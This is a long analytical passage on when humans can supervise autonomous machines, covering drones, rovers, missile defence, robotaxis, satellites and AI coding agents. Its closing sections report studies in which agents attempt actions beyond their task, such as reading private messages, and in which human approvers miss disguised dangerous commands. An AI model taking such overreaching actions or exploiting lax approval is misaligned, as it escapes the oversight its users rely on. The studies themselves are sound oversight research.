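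The same terminals now connect peaceful machines in remote places. A research station in the desert, a mine, a fishing boat or a tractor on a very large farm used to be out of reach unless somebody built a mast or paid for an expensive satellite telephone. A low satellite covers only a small circle of the Earth, so good coverage takes a great many of them. De Curtò and colleagues calculate that 112 satellites at a height of 700 km would cover about 65% of the Earth at any moment, for users who need the satellite at least 30 degrees above the horizon. Starlink has several thousand. For a machine with electricity and a clear view of the sky, the link now costs fairly little compared with the machine itself. When an operator says in 2026 that a harvester works out of contact, it is usually because nobody has fitted a terminal or nobody wants to pay someone to look at what it sends.

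Links are still difficult to maintain inside places such as tunnels, large buildings and thick forest, but these are seldom far from a place where a cable or a radio repeater could start. An officer told the Kyiv Independent that fibre drones already fly into sheds and hangars.

A link can also be missing because the owner of the satellites refuses to provide it. According to The Irish Times (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in August that he had made little headway in persuading Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, to let Ukrainian drones use it inside Russia. The satellites are overhead and the terminals work, so the obstacle is Musk's refusal, which Ukraine cannot simply pay to remove. The drone's pilot cannot get the link, but Musk could allow it, so whether the link is impossible depends, as feasibility generally does, on whose actions one is asking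 about. The case is a poor argument for autonomy in general, since Starlink rarely turns away ordinary customers who pay.

Without the satellites, a drone on a long flight into jammed territory may have no link at all. An expert who spoke to the Ukrainian news agency UNN for *Without GPS and constant communication* gave the example of a drone that has to fly 200 km on its own. An error on the way could make it a danger to its own side or to civilians, so he expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term. He sees the missing link as a reason to limit what the drone may do.

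### Machines that keep silent

Some machines have a link but must not use it, because anyone listening can detect a transmission and often locate its source. A submarine, or an underwater vehicle mapping an enemy minefield, may defeat its purpose by sending a single report, and perhaps be destroyed along with any crew. Spending more on antennas doesn't help, because the better the signal carries, the more people may hear it.

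The fibre drones can stay hidden without losing contact with their operators. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable* describes strikes at 50 km with no radio signal to reveal the drone. Detectors that warn soldiers of approaching drones by picking up radio signals miss them too. Within the length of the cable, a person can supervise a hidden drone as closely as any other.

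Stealth restricts sending more than receiving, because a machine does not reveal itself by receiving a signal. Navies have long sent orders to submerged submarines by very low-frequency radio, which reaches a little way into the sea and carries text only slowly. A hidden machine could listen for a recall order in the same way if it came close enough to the surface. The person ashore could then stop the mission if the war ended or the political situation changed but, without reports from the machine, would not know if it was about to hit the wrong ship.

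As long as the vehicle must stay hidden, it therefore cannot report, and buying a better link would not change that. But the need to hide depends on someone's judgment that staying hidden is worth more than being able to check on the vehicle. A commander can instead let it surface and report before it does anything irreversible, and accept a higher risk of discovery. This may be unnecessary for a vehicle that only takes measurements, because its record will later show almost anything that went wrong. The case for reporting is stronger when the vehicle carries a weapon.

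### Which absences are real

| Case | How long the link is missing | What would restore it | Kind of absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover out of view of a relay | Most of each day | More orbiters, at up to $700 million for the next one | By choice |
| Mars behind the Sun | About 18 days in 26 months | A relay to one side of the Sun | For a known period |
| Survey near the edge of the ice | The whole dive without a fibre | A fibre from the ship | By choice |
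| Long survey under an ice shelf | Up to the life of the batteries | A line of relays through the ice | Real |
| Jammed drone within about 50 km | Often the last kilometre | Fibre, nearly $1,000 for 30 km | By choice |
| Jammed drone further away, with no satellite service | Possibly the rest of the flight | Nothing its own side can buy | Real |
| Machine on land or at sea under open sky | Until somebody fits a terminal | A terminal for about $300, and a subscription | By choice |
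| Machine in hiding | As long as it hides | Fibre at short range, otherwise a risk of discovery | Real for reports, much less so for orders |

The rows marked "real" include important uses. People have good reasons to explore under ice shelves, and armies will keep sending machines where the enemy can jam or hear them. In these cases, requiring a person to watch throughout would mean not sending the machine at all, and anyone who proposes that requirement should openly acknowledge this.

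Operators can prepare for these gaps to different degrees. Before the launch, the scientists in Gothenburg knew roughly where Ran would be out of contact and for how long at most, so they could plan its route and its instructions for handling problems accordingly. A submarine's crew also know when they will be out of contact. In a jammed area, the enemy picks the moment, which may come after the pilot has seen a target but before anyone has confirmed it, so a plan for that gap has to cover every point in the mission at which the link might fail.

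## Whether a person would be too slow, and who set the deadline

When a signal can get through, the next question is whether a person can use it in time. A person is fast enough if

τ + h + a < D

where τ is the round-trip time, h is the time the person takes to notice the problem and decide, a is the time the machine takes to carry out the command, and D is the deadline. These figures belong to a particular problem, so the same machine can pass the test for one kind of trouble and fail it for another.

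The decision time is the hardest to estimate. A driver can react in a few tenths of a second, but judging an unfamiliar scene takes much longer. *Lunar science real-time operations and mission systems integration definitions and practices* (Mirmalek, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the team that will drive NASA's next lunar rover, whose assessments take from seconds to minutes. An average can mislead, because someone who usually answers in 20 seconds but occasionally needs two minutes will sometimes miss a 30-second deadline. A cautious operator therefore uses the slow times in the test.

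### A rover, an underwater vehicle and a landing

NASA (2026) expects to fly its lunar rover, VIPER, in 2027 to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. According to NASA's *VIPER Lunar Operations*, however, drivers will wait 6 to 10 seconds between sending a command and seeing its result, so most of the delay must come from the equipment along the way, not the distance.

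VIPER drives at up to 20 centimetres a second. At that speed, it would hit a rock that its camera shows 4.5 metres ahead in 22.5 seconds. The signals may take 10 of those seconds, leaving a tight 12.5 for the driver and the brakes. At half the speed, the driver and the brakes would have 35 seconds. At 50 km/h, the rover would travel 139 metres in the 10 seconds before any command could take effect.

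For a moving vehicle, then, D = d / v, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed, which the operator chooses. A person can supervise the vehicle as long as v < d / (τ + h + a).

The same calculation applies to an underwater vehicle 10 km from its ship, if the two have a sound link that reaches that far. Sound takes about 13 seconds to go there and back. If the vehicle travels at 1.5 metres a second and its sonar detects a wall of ice 100 metres ahead, the deadline is 67 seconds. If a person takes 20 seconds to decide and the vehicle takes 5 seconds to turn, the total is 38 seconds, which meets the deadline. But if the sonar detects the wall only at 30 metres, the deadline is 20 seconds, and the signals and the turn leave the person about 2 seconds to decide.

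A person on Earth cannot affect a Mars landing once the descent has begun. The descent takes about seven minutes (420 seconds), and de Curtò and colleagues use a round-trip signal time of 840 seconds. Even if the person decided instantly, the command would reach the capsule about seven minutes after it landed.

### A score that leaves out the deadline

De Curtò and colleagues give each mission an Autonomy Necessity Score of log₁₀(τ + 1) / 5, a formula with no term for critical events. Yet they introduce the score as derived from the ratio of the round-trip time to the timescale of those events, which would be close to the inequality above.

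So two missions with the same delay always get the same score. Mars navigation satellites score 0.585, the same as the Mars landing, although a satellite in a stable orbit can usually wait for instructions and a falling capsule cannot. A rover parked on Mars when the planet is furthest from Earth, with a round-trip signal delay of 44 minutes, would score 0.68, so by this measure it needs more autonomy than the landing.

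The score also misses short deadlines near Earth. One of their designs is a network of satellites that must hand over a hypersonic target within half a second. A signal takes a second to travel to the ground and back, so no person on the ground could take part, yet the design scores only 0.06.

The lowest score, 0.008, goes to the five minesweeping vehicles, which imitate a ship's magnetic field and sound to set off mines. By the paper's calculation, they must stay synchronized to within 41 milliseconds, less than half of even the doubtful 100-millisecond round trip used for their score. The score would not change if their sound link failed. De Curtò and colleagues write that the hostile surroundings matter more than the delay for these vehicles, so the score leaves out what they consider the main difficulty.

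The paper does contain the right comparison, in a chart that plots each mission's delay against the time its events allow. A single number can keep both if it is the ratio

R = (τ + h + a) / D

A person is too slow when R is 1 or more. If there is no link, τ is infinite, and so is R. If the system can wait in a safe state, D is so long that R is almost zero.

| Case | τ | h + a (assumed) | D | R | Autonomy Necessity Score |
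|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars landing | 840 s | 0 | 420 s | 2.0 | 0.585 |
| Rover parked on Mars, greatest distance | 2,640 s | Hours | No practical limit | About 0 | 0.68 |
| Lunar rover at 10 cm/s, rock 4.5 m ahead | 10 s | 11 s | 45 s | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Underwater vehicle, ice 100 m ahead | 13 s | 25 s | 67 s | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Handover between satellites | 1 s | 0 | 0.5 s | 2.0 | 0.06 |

The ratio is harder to use than distance, which anyone can look up, because someone has to estimate a deadline for every kind of problem.

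An R above 1 doesn't mean the machine will decide well. De Curtò and colleagues gave three language models ten invented mission faults, and the best model chose correctly in 80% of them. On average, the models reported a confidence of 0.84 when they were right and 0.82 when they were wrong. Ten cases are few, but on this evidence a designer could not use the models' confidence to identify the decisions that most need a rule written beforehand.

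### Bringing the person closer

The simplest way to shorten τ is to move the person. The United States Air Force flew many of its Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan by satellite from bases in Nevada. A delay of a second or more hardly matters to a drone cruising at several thousand metres, but it is dangerous near the runway, because the error has changed by the time the pilot's correction takes effect. So a second crew at an airfield in the region took over by direct radio for take-off and landing. The Air Force has since developed automatic landing for the Reaper, which can replace many of those crews, but the crews had already shown that people could do the job.

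Astronauts could do the same for rovers. From lunar orbit, they could steer one with a delay of less than half a second, even on the far side, which has no direct view of Earth. Experimenters used a rover on Earth to simulate steering from lunar orbit and from Earth, and found that exploring took two and a half times as long with the 2.6-second delay from Earth.

A crew orbiting Mars would cut the signal delay during a landing to almost nothing, at the enormous cost discussed earlier. Even then, the crew could supervise only part of the seven-minute descent, because it includes several shorter deadlines. If the parachute tore, for example, a person would have a few seconds to understand what had happened and choose a remedy.

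### Moving in small steps

An operator who cannot shorten the delay can make a small movement, stop, look at the result and then make the next one. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, traces research on this method to experiments that William Ferrell published in 1965. In a NASA test that Pennington reported in *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays* (1983), four volunteers used a simulated robot arm to put a probe into a series of holes, with delays of up to two seconds. At delays of a quarter of a second or more, they stopped controlling the arm continuously and began to move and wait. The time they took rose linearly with the delay, but their accuracy stayed the same.

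If a job takes T₀ without delay and needs N stops, it takes roughly T₀ + Nτ with a delay of τ at each stop. VIPER's planned route is 20 km long, and a stop every 4.5 metres makes about 4,400 stops. At 10 seconds each, the delays add about 12 hours to a 100-day mission. With Mars at its greatest distance from Earth and a permanent link, the same stops there would add about 136 days. This is why people on Earth can drive a lunar rover but send a Mars rover a plan for the day.

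Tests with a larger vehicle support the lunar half of this comparison. *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* (Litaker, Beaton and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulations of driving a crew rover from Earth, one with delays of 0 and 4 seconds and the other with 6 and 8. Every operator finished every route. With a delay, they drove more slowly, braked more often and reported a much heavier workload. The two simulations are only loosely comparable, because drivers in the second had better aids and three hours of training instead of half an hour. NASA wanted to know whether a remote driver could cover 6 km in 24 hours. Operators in the second simulation chose to cruise at 1 to 1.5 km/h, and at that speed the distance would take four to six hours. NASA now plans for operators on Earth to drive its crew rovers up to 6 km a day.

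Some researchers think much less of the method. *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021) cites experiments in which moving and waiting proved ineffective even with a delay of about 0.3 seconds. Researchers may disagree partly because they judge the method by different standards. Pennington told his volunteers that accuracy mattered more than time, so they were free to wait. The method also needs a machine that can safely stand still between steps. A probe in front of a hole can do this, but a surgical robot may not be able to if the patient is bleeding. *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (2019) cites 300 milliseconds as the delay at which surgeons began to consider remote operations unsafe, and notes that overshooting has appeared with delays as short as 50 milliseconds.

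### Showing the operator the future

Much of the difficulty of steering with a delay is that the driver has to remember every command still on its way and work out where the vehicle will be once it has carried them all out. In tests by J. L. Adams at Stanford in the early 1960s, drivers kept a slow vehicle on its course 98% of the time with no delay, 55% with a one-second delay and 25% with two seconds.

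A predictive display does this arithmetic for the driver. The computer immediately applies each command to a model of the vehicle and draws the result over the delayed picture. In *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (1966), Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn tested one with 30 drivers and the Moon's delay of 2.6 seconds. The computer added up the steering commands from the previous 2.6 seconds and moved a marker on the screen to where they would take the vehicle. The drivers did better with the marker at all four speeds and on all four kinds of ground. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) reports a more recent test by Dybvik, in which a simple predictive display improved the performance of 57 participants by 20%.

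Sheridan attributes the gain to fewer pauses. An operator who can already see the likely result of a movement can make several more before stopping to check.

However, the marker predicts only the effects of the driver's own commands. If a rock rolls into the road, the news still takes its full time to reach Earth, and the command to brake still takes its full time to return. A predictive display therefore makes routine driving faster and easier but does not shorten τ for surprises, which are the main reason for having a supervisor. Newer displays generate the missing picture. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) tests off-the-shelf video models for remote driving. A generated picture might help a driver steer, but it could not be relied on to show an obstacle that the camera has not yet seen.

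In *Prescient teleoperation*, a humanoid robot predicts what its operator will do over the next second or two and does it before the command arrives, so the operator sees real pictures in step with their own movements. This makes the work easier, but the robot is acting on a guess about the operator's decision, and if the operator changes their mind, the new command arrives too late.

### Leaving the fast part to something local

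In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan published a more general answer called supervisory control. The operator sends a goal and some limits, and a computer beside the machine handles the movements that need quick reactions. Sheridan writes that this has advantages even without a delay, because a distant operator may react too slowly to stop a gripper from dropping something. The local computer handles the short deadlines, leaving the person with the longer ones. This works only if the computer can handle those movements, and in 2019 *Motion Scaling Solutions* still described the approach as practical only in structured environments, which do not include a surgical patient's body.

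The local helper can also be a person. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, a NASA report by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes an earlier study in which an expert guided people with no ultrasound experience as they scanned a patient. Delays of up to 5 seconds did not impair the expert's ability to get high-quality images. That is more than 16 times the delay that worried the surgeons. The person holding the probe controls its pressure from moment to moment, and if an image is unclear, they only have to retake it.

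Their own 2012 experiment covered much longer delays. Astronauts in a mock spacecraft and flight controllers in Houston worked through a two-hour schedule with delays from 1.2 to 300 seconds, sometimes with equipment failures or a medical emergency. When they used the voice links and paper-like procedures of the International Space Station, the crew's workload rose between 50 and 300 seconds. When they used text messages, shared displays of each procedure and software that diagnosed faults, it stayed level or fell. The findings were preliminary, and they are weak evidence of how a robot would manage, because the crew were trained people who could look after themselves. But they suggest that much of the burden of delay comes from the tools.

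Direct control has also worked over longer delays than researchers expected. Sheridan wrote that feeding forces back continuously to an operator's hand could not work through a delay, because the late push makes the hand unsteady. In November 1999, Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues used this kind of feedback to control a robot arm on a satellite from a Japanese ground station (*Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling*, 2004). The system stayed stable with a round-trip delay of about seven seconds while operators traced a slope and put a peg in a hole.

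### Deadlines that nature sets

After these remedies, some deadlines are still too short. It then matters who set them, because that decides whether anyone could lengthen them.

The deadline in the Mars landing comes from nature. The capsule cannot stop, and no engineer knows how to stretch the descent to half an hour. The deadlines for responding to a failing heart or a burning engine also come from nature.

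Natural deadlines are often long, however. Near the Moon's south pole, the Sun stays so low that long, moving shadows can overtake a rover that has stopped. The VIPER rover cannot survive more than 50 hours of continuous darkness, a real deadline that its drivers on Earth can easily meet. The operator partly sets many other deadlines, such as when a rover will reach the rock ahead of it.

### Ninety seconds against a missile

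An enemy who launches a missile sets a deadline that the defender cannot negotiate. Emil Michael, whose dispute with Anthropic centred on such a case, told Pirate Wires (2026) that it is impractical to put people in space to see, target and shoot a missile in the 90 seconds available. That is true, but a person could supervise from the ground, since the radio link to a low satellite takes about a second for a round trip. A computer could choose the target and aim the weapon while the person watched with a veto. The 90 seconds therefore rule out a human gunner more clearly than a human supervisor.

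Whether the supervisor has enough time depends mostly on how long the interceptor takes to reach its target. In the version where it must strike within 90 seconds of launch, suppose for illustration that the satellites need 30 seconds to detect the launch and work out its path. The deadline is then 60 seconds from the first usable warning. If the interceptor flies for 45 seconds and the link takes one, the supervisor's time, h, must be less than 14 seconds. Someone who is already watching and knows what would justify stopping a shot could stop it in that time, but could not call a superior first. With more interceptors in orbit, the nearest would be closer, and if its flight took 22 seconds, the supervisor would have 37.

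A person may be able to do little in a few seconds, but people can decide a great deal beforehand. They can choose when to arm the system, which launch areas and flight paths it may treat as hostile, how many interceptors it may fire and when it must switch itself off. The most important of these decisions may concern rockets that are not missiles. In the first minutes of flight, a rocket carrying a satellite or crew can look much like a missile, and destroying one by mistake would be far worse than wasting an interceptor. Launch operators normally announce their plans in advance to keep aircraft and ships away, so the people who set the limits can exclude those launches. They cannot know in advance about an unannounced rocket from an unexpected place. For that case they have to choose a default, and so decide whether they would rather risk destroying a harmless rocket or letting a missile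 through.

Michael's other example is hundreds of drones that descend on a base at night. If the radar detects 300 drones at 2 km and they fly at 80 km/h, they arrive in 90 seconds, which leaves 0.3 seconds to approve each one. A person could approve the defence against the whole swarm at once, but if the laser needs even a second for each drone, it has to start immediately. A person would therefore have no time to approve the defence during the attack, but could still veto it and stop the firing if a friendly aircraft appears. Everyone is asleep in Michael's story, but the base could solve that part of the problem by keeping a sentry awake, as bases have long done.

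### Deadlines that operators set for themselves

Whether a person is too slow to supervise a machine depends on the time before harm. A program may take a thousand steps a second, yet its owner may still have a week to correct the result. Liu and Xu make the wrong comparison when they call direct supervision impossible, because they compare human reactions with the machine's speed. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they tie human control to informed choices within "adequate timeframes", which is much closer to the inequality.

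For a loss that grows steadily, the deadline is D = L / r, where L is the largest loss the owner will accept and r is the rate at which the machine can cause it. Suppose the agent in Ian Foster's example, which rents extra computers when it detects a fault, can spend $100 a minute, and its company will accept a loss of $2,000. A person then has 20 minutes to step in. If the company lowers r by limiting the agent to $10 a minute, the person has more than three hours, and the agent is just as capable as before.

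Some harm, such as a deleted file or a sent message, is complete as soon as the action happens. In these cases the operator can add a delay before the action takes effect. Many email programs already hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send", and an operator can keep a deleted database for a week before erasing it. If an agent needs an immediate answer because its owner gave it the power to delete things immediately, the owner set that deadline.

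Fast trading is a harder case because many owners set the pace together. Trading firms' computers respond to a change in price within millionths of a second, so no person can approve each trade. In 2016 American regulators approved a stock exchange, IEX, that delays orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through about 60 km of coiled optical fibre. This "speed bump" gives the exchange time to update its prices before the fastest traders can exploit the old ones. It shows that the deadline comes from the rules of the market and that an exchange can lengthen it. The delay is still too short for a person to take part in the decision, since even the quickest human reaction takes several hundred times longer.

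Other rules extend the deadline enough for people to act. During the Flash Crash of 2010, an automatic safeguard on a Chicago exchange paused trading in the main share-index futures for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the market falls by 7% in a day, as they did several times in March 2020. That gives a firm's staff enough time to check what their programs are doing and switch them off.

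### The competitor who will not wait

A trading firm can fairly reply that it did not write the market's rules, and that if it alone makes its computers wait for a person, a rival will take every good trade first. The firm cannot change its rivals' speed. The deadline is still a human choice, but telling the firm so doesn't help it, because other people make that choice.

The reply is right about a single firm, which cannot supervise each trade and stay in business. The exchange or the regulator is therefore the right body to lengthen the deadline, because either can slow every firm at once, so that no firm loses its place by waiting. The industry as a whole could then supervise each trade and stay in business.

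How much the reply excuses depends on what happens to whoever comes second. In fast trading the second firm gets nothing, so a delay of a thousandth of a second can cost the whole profit. A company that sells software two days after its rival usually loses some customers and keeps most of them. Network defense falls between these extremes. An attacker inside a company's network may copy files within minutes, so an agent defending the network cannot always wait for a person. But the agent can immediately take a step that a person can undo, such as disconnecting the affected computer, and leave any permanent step until someone has looked.

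The reply is strongest for armies, because they have no exchange that can slow both sides. They could agree to keep a person in the decision, but that would be hard to check. An exchange can see the time of every order it receives, whereas a drone whose pilot has a veto looks the same from outside as one without a pilot. An army that fears its enemy will cheat therefore has a better reason to match the enemy's speed than a software company has to match its competitor's.

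## What supervision costs where it is possible

When a communication link exists and there is time for a person to respond, the cost of supervision depends mainly on how many machines one person can supervise. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a way to calculate this number, called the fan-out. It depends on how long a machine works acceptably unattended (the neglect time) and how long a person then needs to set it right (the interaction time).

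fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a warehouse robot works well for 30 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. The fan-out, the number of robots one supervisor can handle, is 32 / 2 = 16. While the supervisor helps one robot, the other 15 keep working, and the first needs help again just as the supervisor finishes with the last. If the supervisor earns $40 an hour, supervision costs $2.50 per machine-hour.

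A high fan-out can reflect either a good robot or an undemanding owner, because it depends on what the owner considers acceptable. An owner who tolerates a few dropped boxes may let the robot run for an hour, which raises the fan-out to 31, while one who doesn't may allow only ten minutes, which lowers it to 6.

### When several machines call at once

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that no two machines need the supervisor at the same time. In practice, machines need help at irregular times and sometimes have to wait. If the 30 minutes and the 2 minutes are averages and the actual times vary at random, standard queueing theory gives these results for one supervisor.

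| Machines per person | Supervisor is busy | Average wait for help | Machine time lost to waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48% of the time | 1.3 minutes | 4% |
| 16 | 86% of the time | 5.4 minutes | 14% |

When one supervisor covers 16 machines, the supervisor is already busy for about four calls in five. The wait counts towards the response time, so if the deadline is five minutes, the supervisor will often be too late, even though two minutes would have been enough for any one machine. An operator who hires too few supervisors can therefore make supervision too slow when it would otherwise have been merely costly.

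If machines can wait safely for a supervisor, the delay only costs money, but it can cost more than the supervisor. For a machine whose time is worth $40 an hour, waiting costs about $5.80 an hour when each person supervises 16 machines and $1.50 when each supervises eight. Adding a second supervisor for the 16 machines costs $2.50 per machine-hour and saves about $4.30.

A larger team helps when calls happen to come close together, because whoever is free takes the next one. It helps much less when one event makes all the machines call at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm, and Waymo said afterwards that the spike in requests had caused a backlog. Staffing based on an average day had left too few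 people for that evening, and some cars stood still in streets that were already jammed.

Fan-out also assumes that somebody notices when a machine needs help. A robot that has dropped a box is easy to spot, but a software agent may keep working after a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An agent that runs for three hours without asking for help may therefore have needed it after half an hour.

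The estimate is harder still when agents hand work to other agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, write that such delegation gives an operator less time to step in and increases the operator's load. A supervisor assigned 16 agents may have 60 to look after once those agents delegate.

### Driverless taxis

Robotaxi companies offer some of the best evidence on how many vehicles each remote worker covers in practice, because regulators and politicians have asked them for it. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The number of vehicles in use per worker is slightly lower, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging. Waymo said a signal typically takes about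 150 milliseconds to reach its American centres and 250 milliseconds to reach those abroad. The worker then needs more time to pick up the request and understand the scene.

Cruise, a rival that General Motors has since closed, gave figures that allow a rough check of the formula. In November 2023 its chief executive said that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time, which implies a fan-out of 25 to 50, but the company employed one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. It also said that its assistants answered 98% of requests within three seconds, which requires assistants who are often idle. The New York Times counted about 1.5 operations staff of all kinds per vehicle, so remote assistants may be a small part of the cost.

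In China, the transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 called for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, told investors in 2025 that one remote assistant could look after 20 of its cars, and that it expected to raise this to 30 by the end of the year. The two ratios may not be comparable, because a remote safety operator and a remote assistant may do different jobs.

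| | Date | Vehicles per remote worker | Cost per vehicle-hour at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ministry's guidelines | December 2023 | 3 | $13.33 |
| Cruise | November 2023 | 15–20 | $2.00–2.67 |
| Pony.ai | 2025 | 20 | $2.00 |
| Waymo | February 2026 | About 43 | $0.93 |

Every row uses the same wage so that the rows can be compared, but Chinese and Filipino workers earn much less. Waymo employs both Americans and Filipinos.

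None of these ratios provides continuous live supervision for every car. Waymo's workers respond when a car's software is uncertain and sends them a question, and nobody is watching the other 42 cars, ready to stop them. A remote person would brake too late for a child who runs into the road, so the car has to handle that itself. For slower decisions, a company could assign one watcher to each car, but it would then pay $40 an hour per car instead of 93 cents and need as many workers as a taxi company with drivers.

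### Satellites that dodge on their own

Satellites in low Earth orbit occasionally have to move to avoid each other or debris. SpaceX's Starlink satellites do this automatically. The company told American regulators that the satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2025, or roughly one every two minutes.

The European Space Agency (ESA), which flies scientific satellites in the same region of space, has people decide whether to move them. It has said that, after software filters out the harmless warnings, about two alerts per satellite per week need an analyst, who may spend hours on one. If the chance of a collision exceeds about 1 in 10,000, several teams prepare a manoeuvre. This works, but it depends on people reaching one another. In September 2019, ESA had to move its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite. SpaceX said a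 fault in its paging system had kept its operator from seeing the latest messages about the risk.

Warnings tend to come days ahead, so a human usually has enough time to decide. Suppose an analyst spent three hours on each Starlink manoeuvre. The 144,000 manoeuvres would take 432,000 hours, or about 450 analysts working full-time for half a year. At $100 an hour, that comes to $43 million. Starlink earns billions of dollars a year, so SpaceX could afford it.

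Paying analysts to review each collision-avoidance manoeuvre would probably be a poor use of money. SpaceX's satellites move when the chance of a collision is as low as about 3 in 10 million, a threshold over 300 times lower than ESA's. SpaceX can set it this low because an extra manoeuvre takes no analyst's time. A company that had to pay for three hours of analysis each time would be tempted to ignore the smaller risks, and its satellites might then collide more often under human supervision than without it. People still set the threshold and the rules for moving. Under a 2021 agreement, for example, Starlink satellites move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft while NASA keeps its own still, so that the two do not move into each other's path.

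### Code that arrives faster than reviewers

Software companies supervise programmers mostly through pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague can examine before they enter the product. These requests provide a good record of what happened to supervision when AI agents began to write the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer had been writing 21.2 a month in early 2025 and wrote 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of this increase reflects company-wide changes, and the researchers' preferred estimate is that AI multiplied the number by about 1.5.

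The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat, and the share that it later reversed did not rise. So they found no sudden drop in quality. But they point out that these measures miss service failures, unnoticed defects and code that is hard to maintain. A high merge rate is also weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient.

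Reviewing changed much more. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company kept roughly the same amount of careful human review but spread it over twice as much code. If the percentages apply to the average developer's output, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose from about eight a month to about nine.

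To bring the share of commented reviews back to 39% in April 2026, colleagues would have had to comment on about eight more pull requests a month for each developer. If a careful review takes an hour, that is one working day a month per developer, which is not an absurd amount. The company was then spending $856 a month per developer on one AI coding tool, up from $42 in July 2025.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in a broader survey of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. For pull requests without signs of AI, the share that a second person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%, or to 40% when the comparison includes only projects that remained active throughout.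 Many of these operators already worked with little review, so the agents explain only part of the gap between their figure and the 80%.

### How much review a given reliability takes

A company that can tell which results are likely to be wrong does not have to review everything. Wang and colleagues cite two agents that were almost equally accurate on their own but needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability. The figures come from *READY or Not* (2026), by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, mainly at Scale AI.

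They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence. The researchers then set a threshold for each system, so that answers above it would stand and a clinician would check the rest. If c is the share of answers that stand without review, p the share of those that are right and q the reviewer's rate of success, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

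R = c × p + (1 − c) × q

On its own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. The researchers wanted to show with statistical confidence that each model, working with a person, would be right at least 76% of the time. GPT-5.4 needed a person for 39.2% of cases. Sonnet 5 needed one for only 29.6%, because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. For Sonnet 5 the formula gives 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.86, about 10 percentage points above the target.

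The reviewers' 90% success rate is an assumption, since no clinician checked the answers. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need reviewers who were right 81% of the time. The 76% accuracy target is also modest for medicine, since it allows errors in nearly one case in four. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of its work. If a review costs $10, supervising Sonnet 5 would cost about $3 a case at the lower target and more than $9 at the higher one, so most of the saving depends on the lower target.

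### What an approval is worth

Money spent on supervision is wasted if the supervisor agrees to everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, though users may have stopped reading them. By default, software now checks the agent's actions and decides which may go ahead.

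Hyrax, a software vendor, reports further figures from Anthropic. Testers stopped 13.6% of disguised dangerous commands (143 of 1,053), while the software stopped 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The exact numbers should be treated with caution, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in a feature that lets its agent run longer and the test used planted commands rather than ordinary work. The decline over a session matches what psychologists have long found about people who watch reliable machines.

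The same figures show that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They clearly read the plans, though the rejections do not prove that they judge them well. A company may get far more from an hour of a developer's attention by asking for a decision on two plans than on 200 commands.

An experiment shows more clearly what people let through, because its designers knew which requests went beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an agent tried seven actions that its task didn't call for, such as reading private messages. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Another group first wrote rules for what the agent could always do, never do, or do only after asking. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them. Including the actions their rules allowed or blocked, about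 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead.

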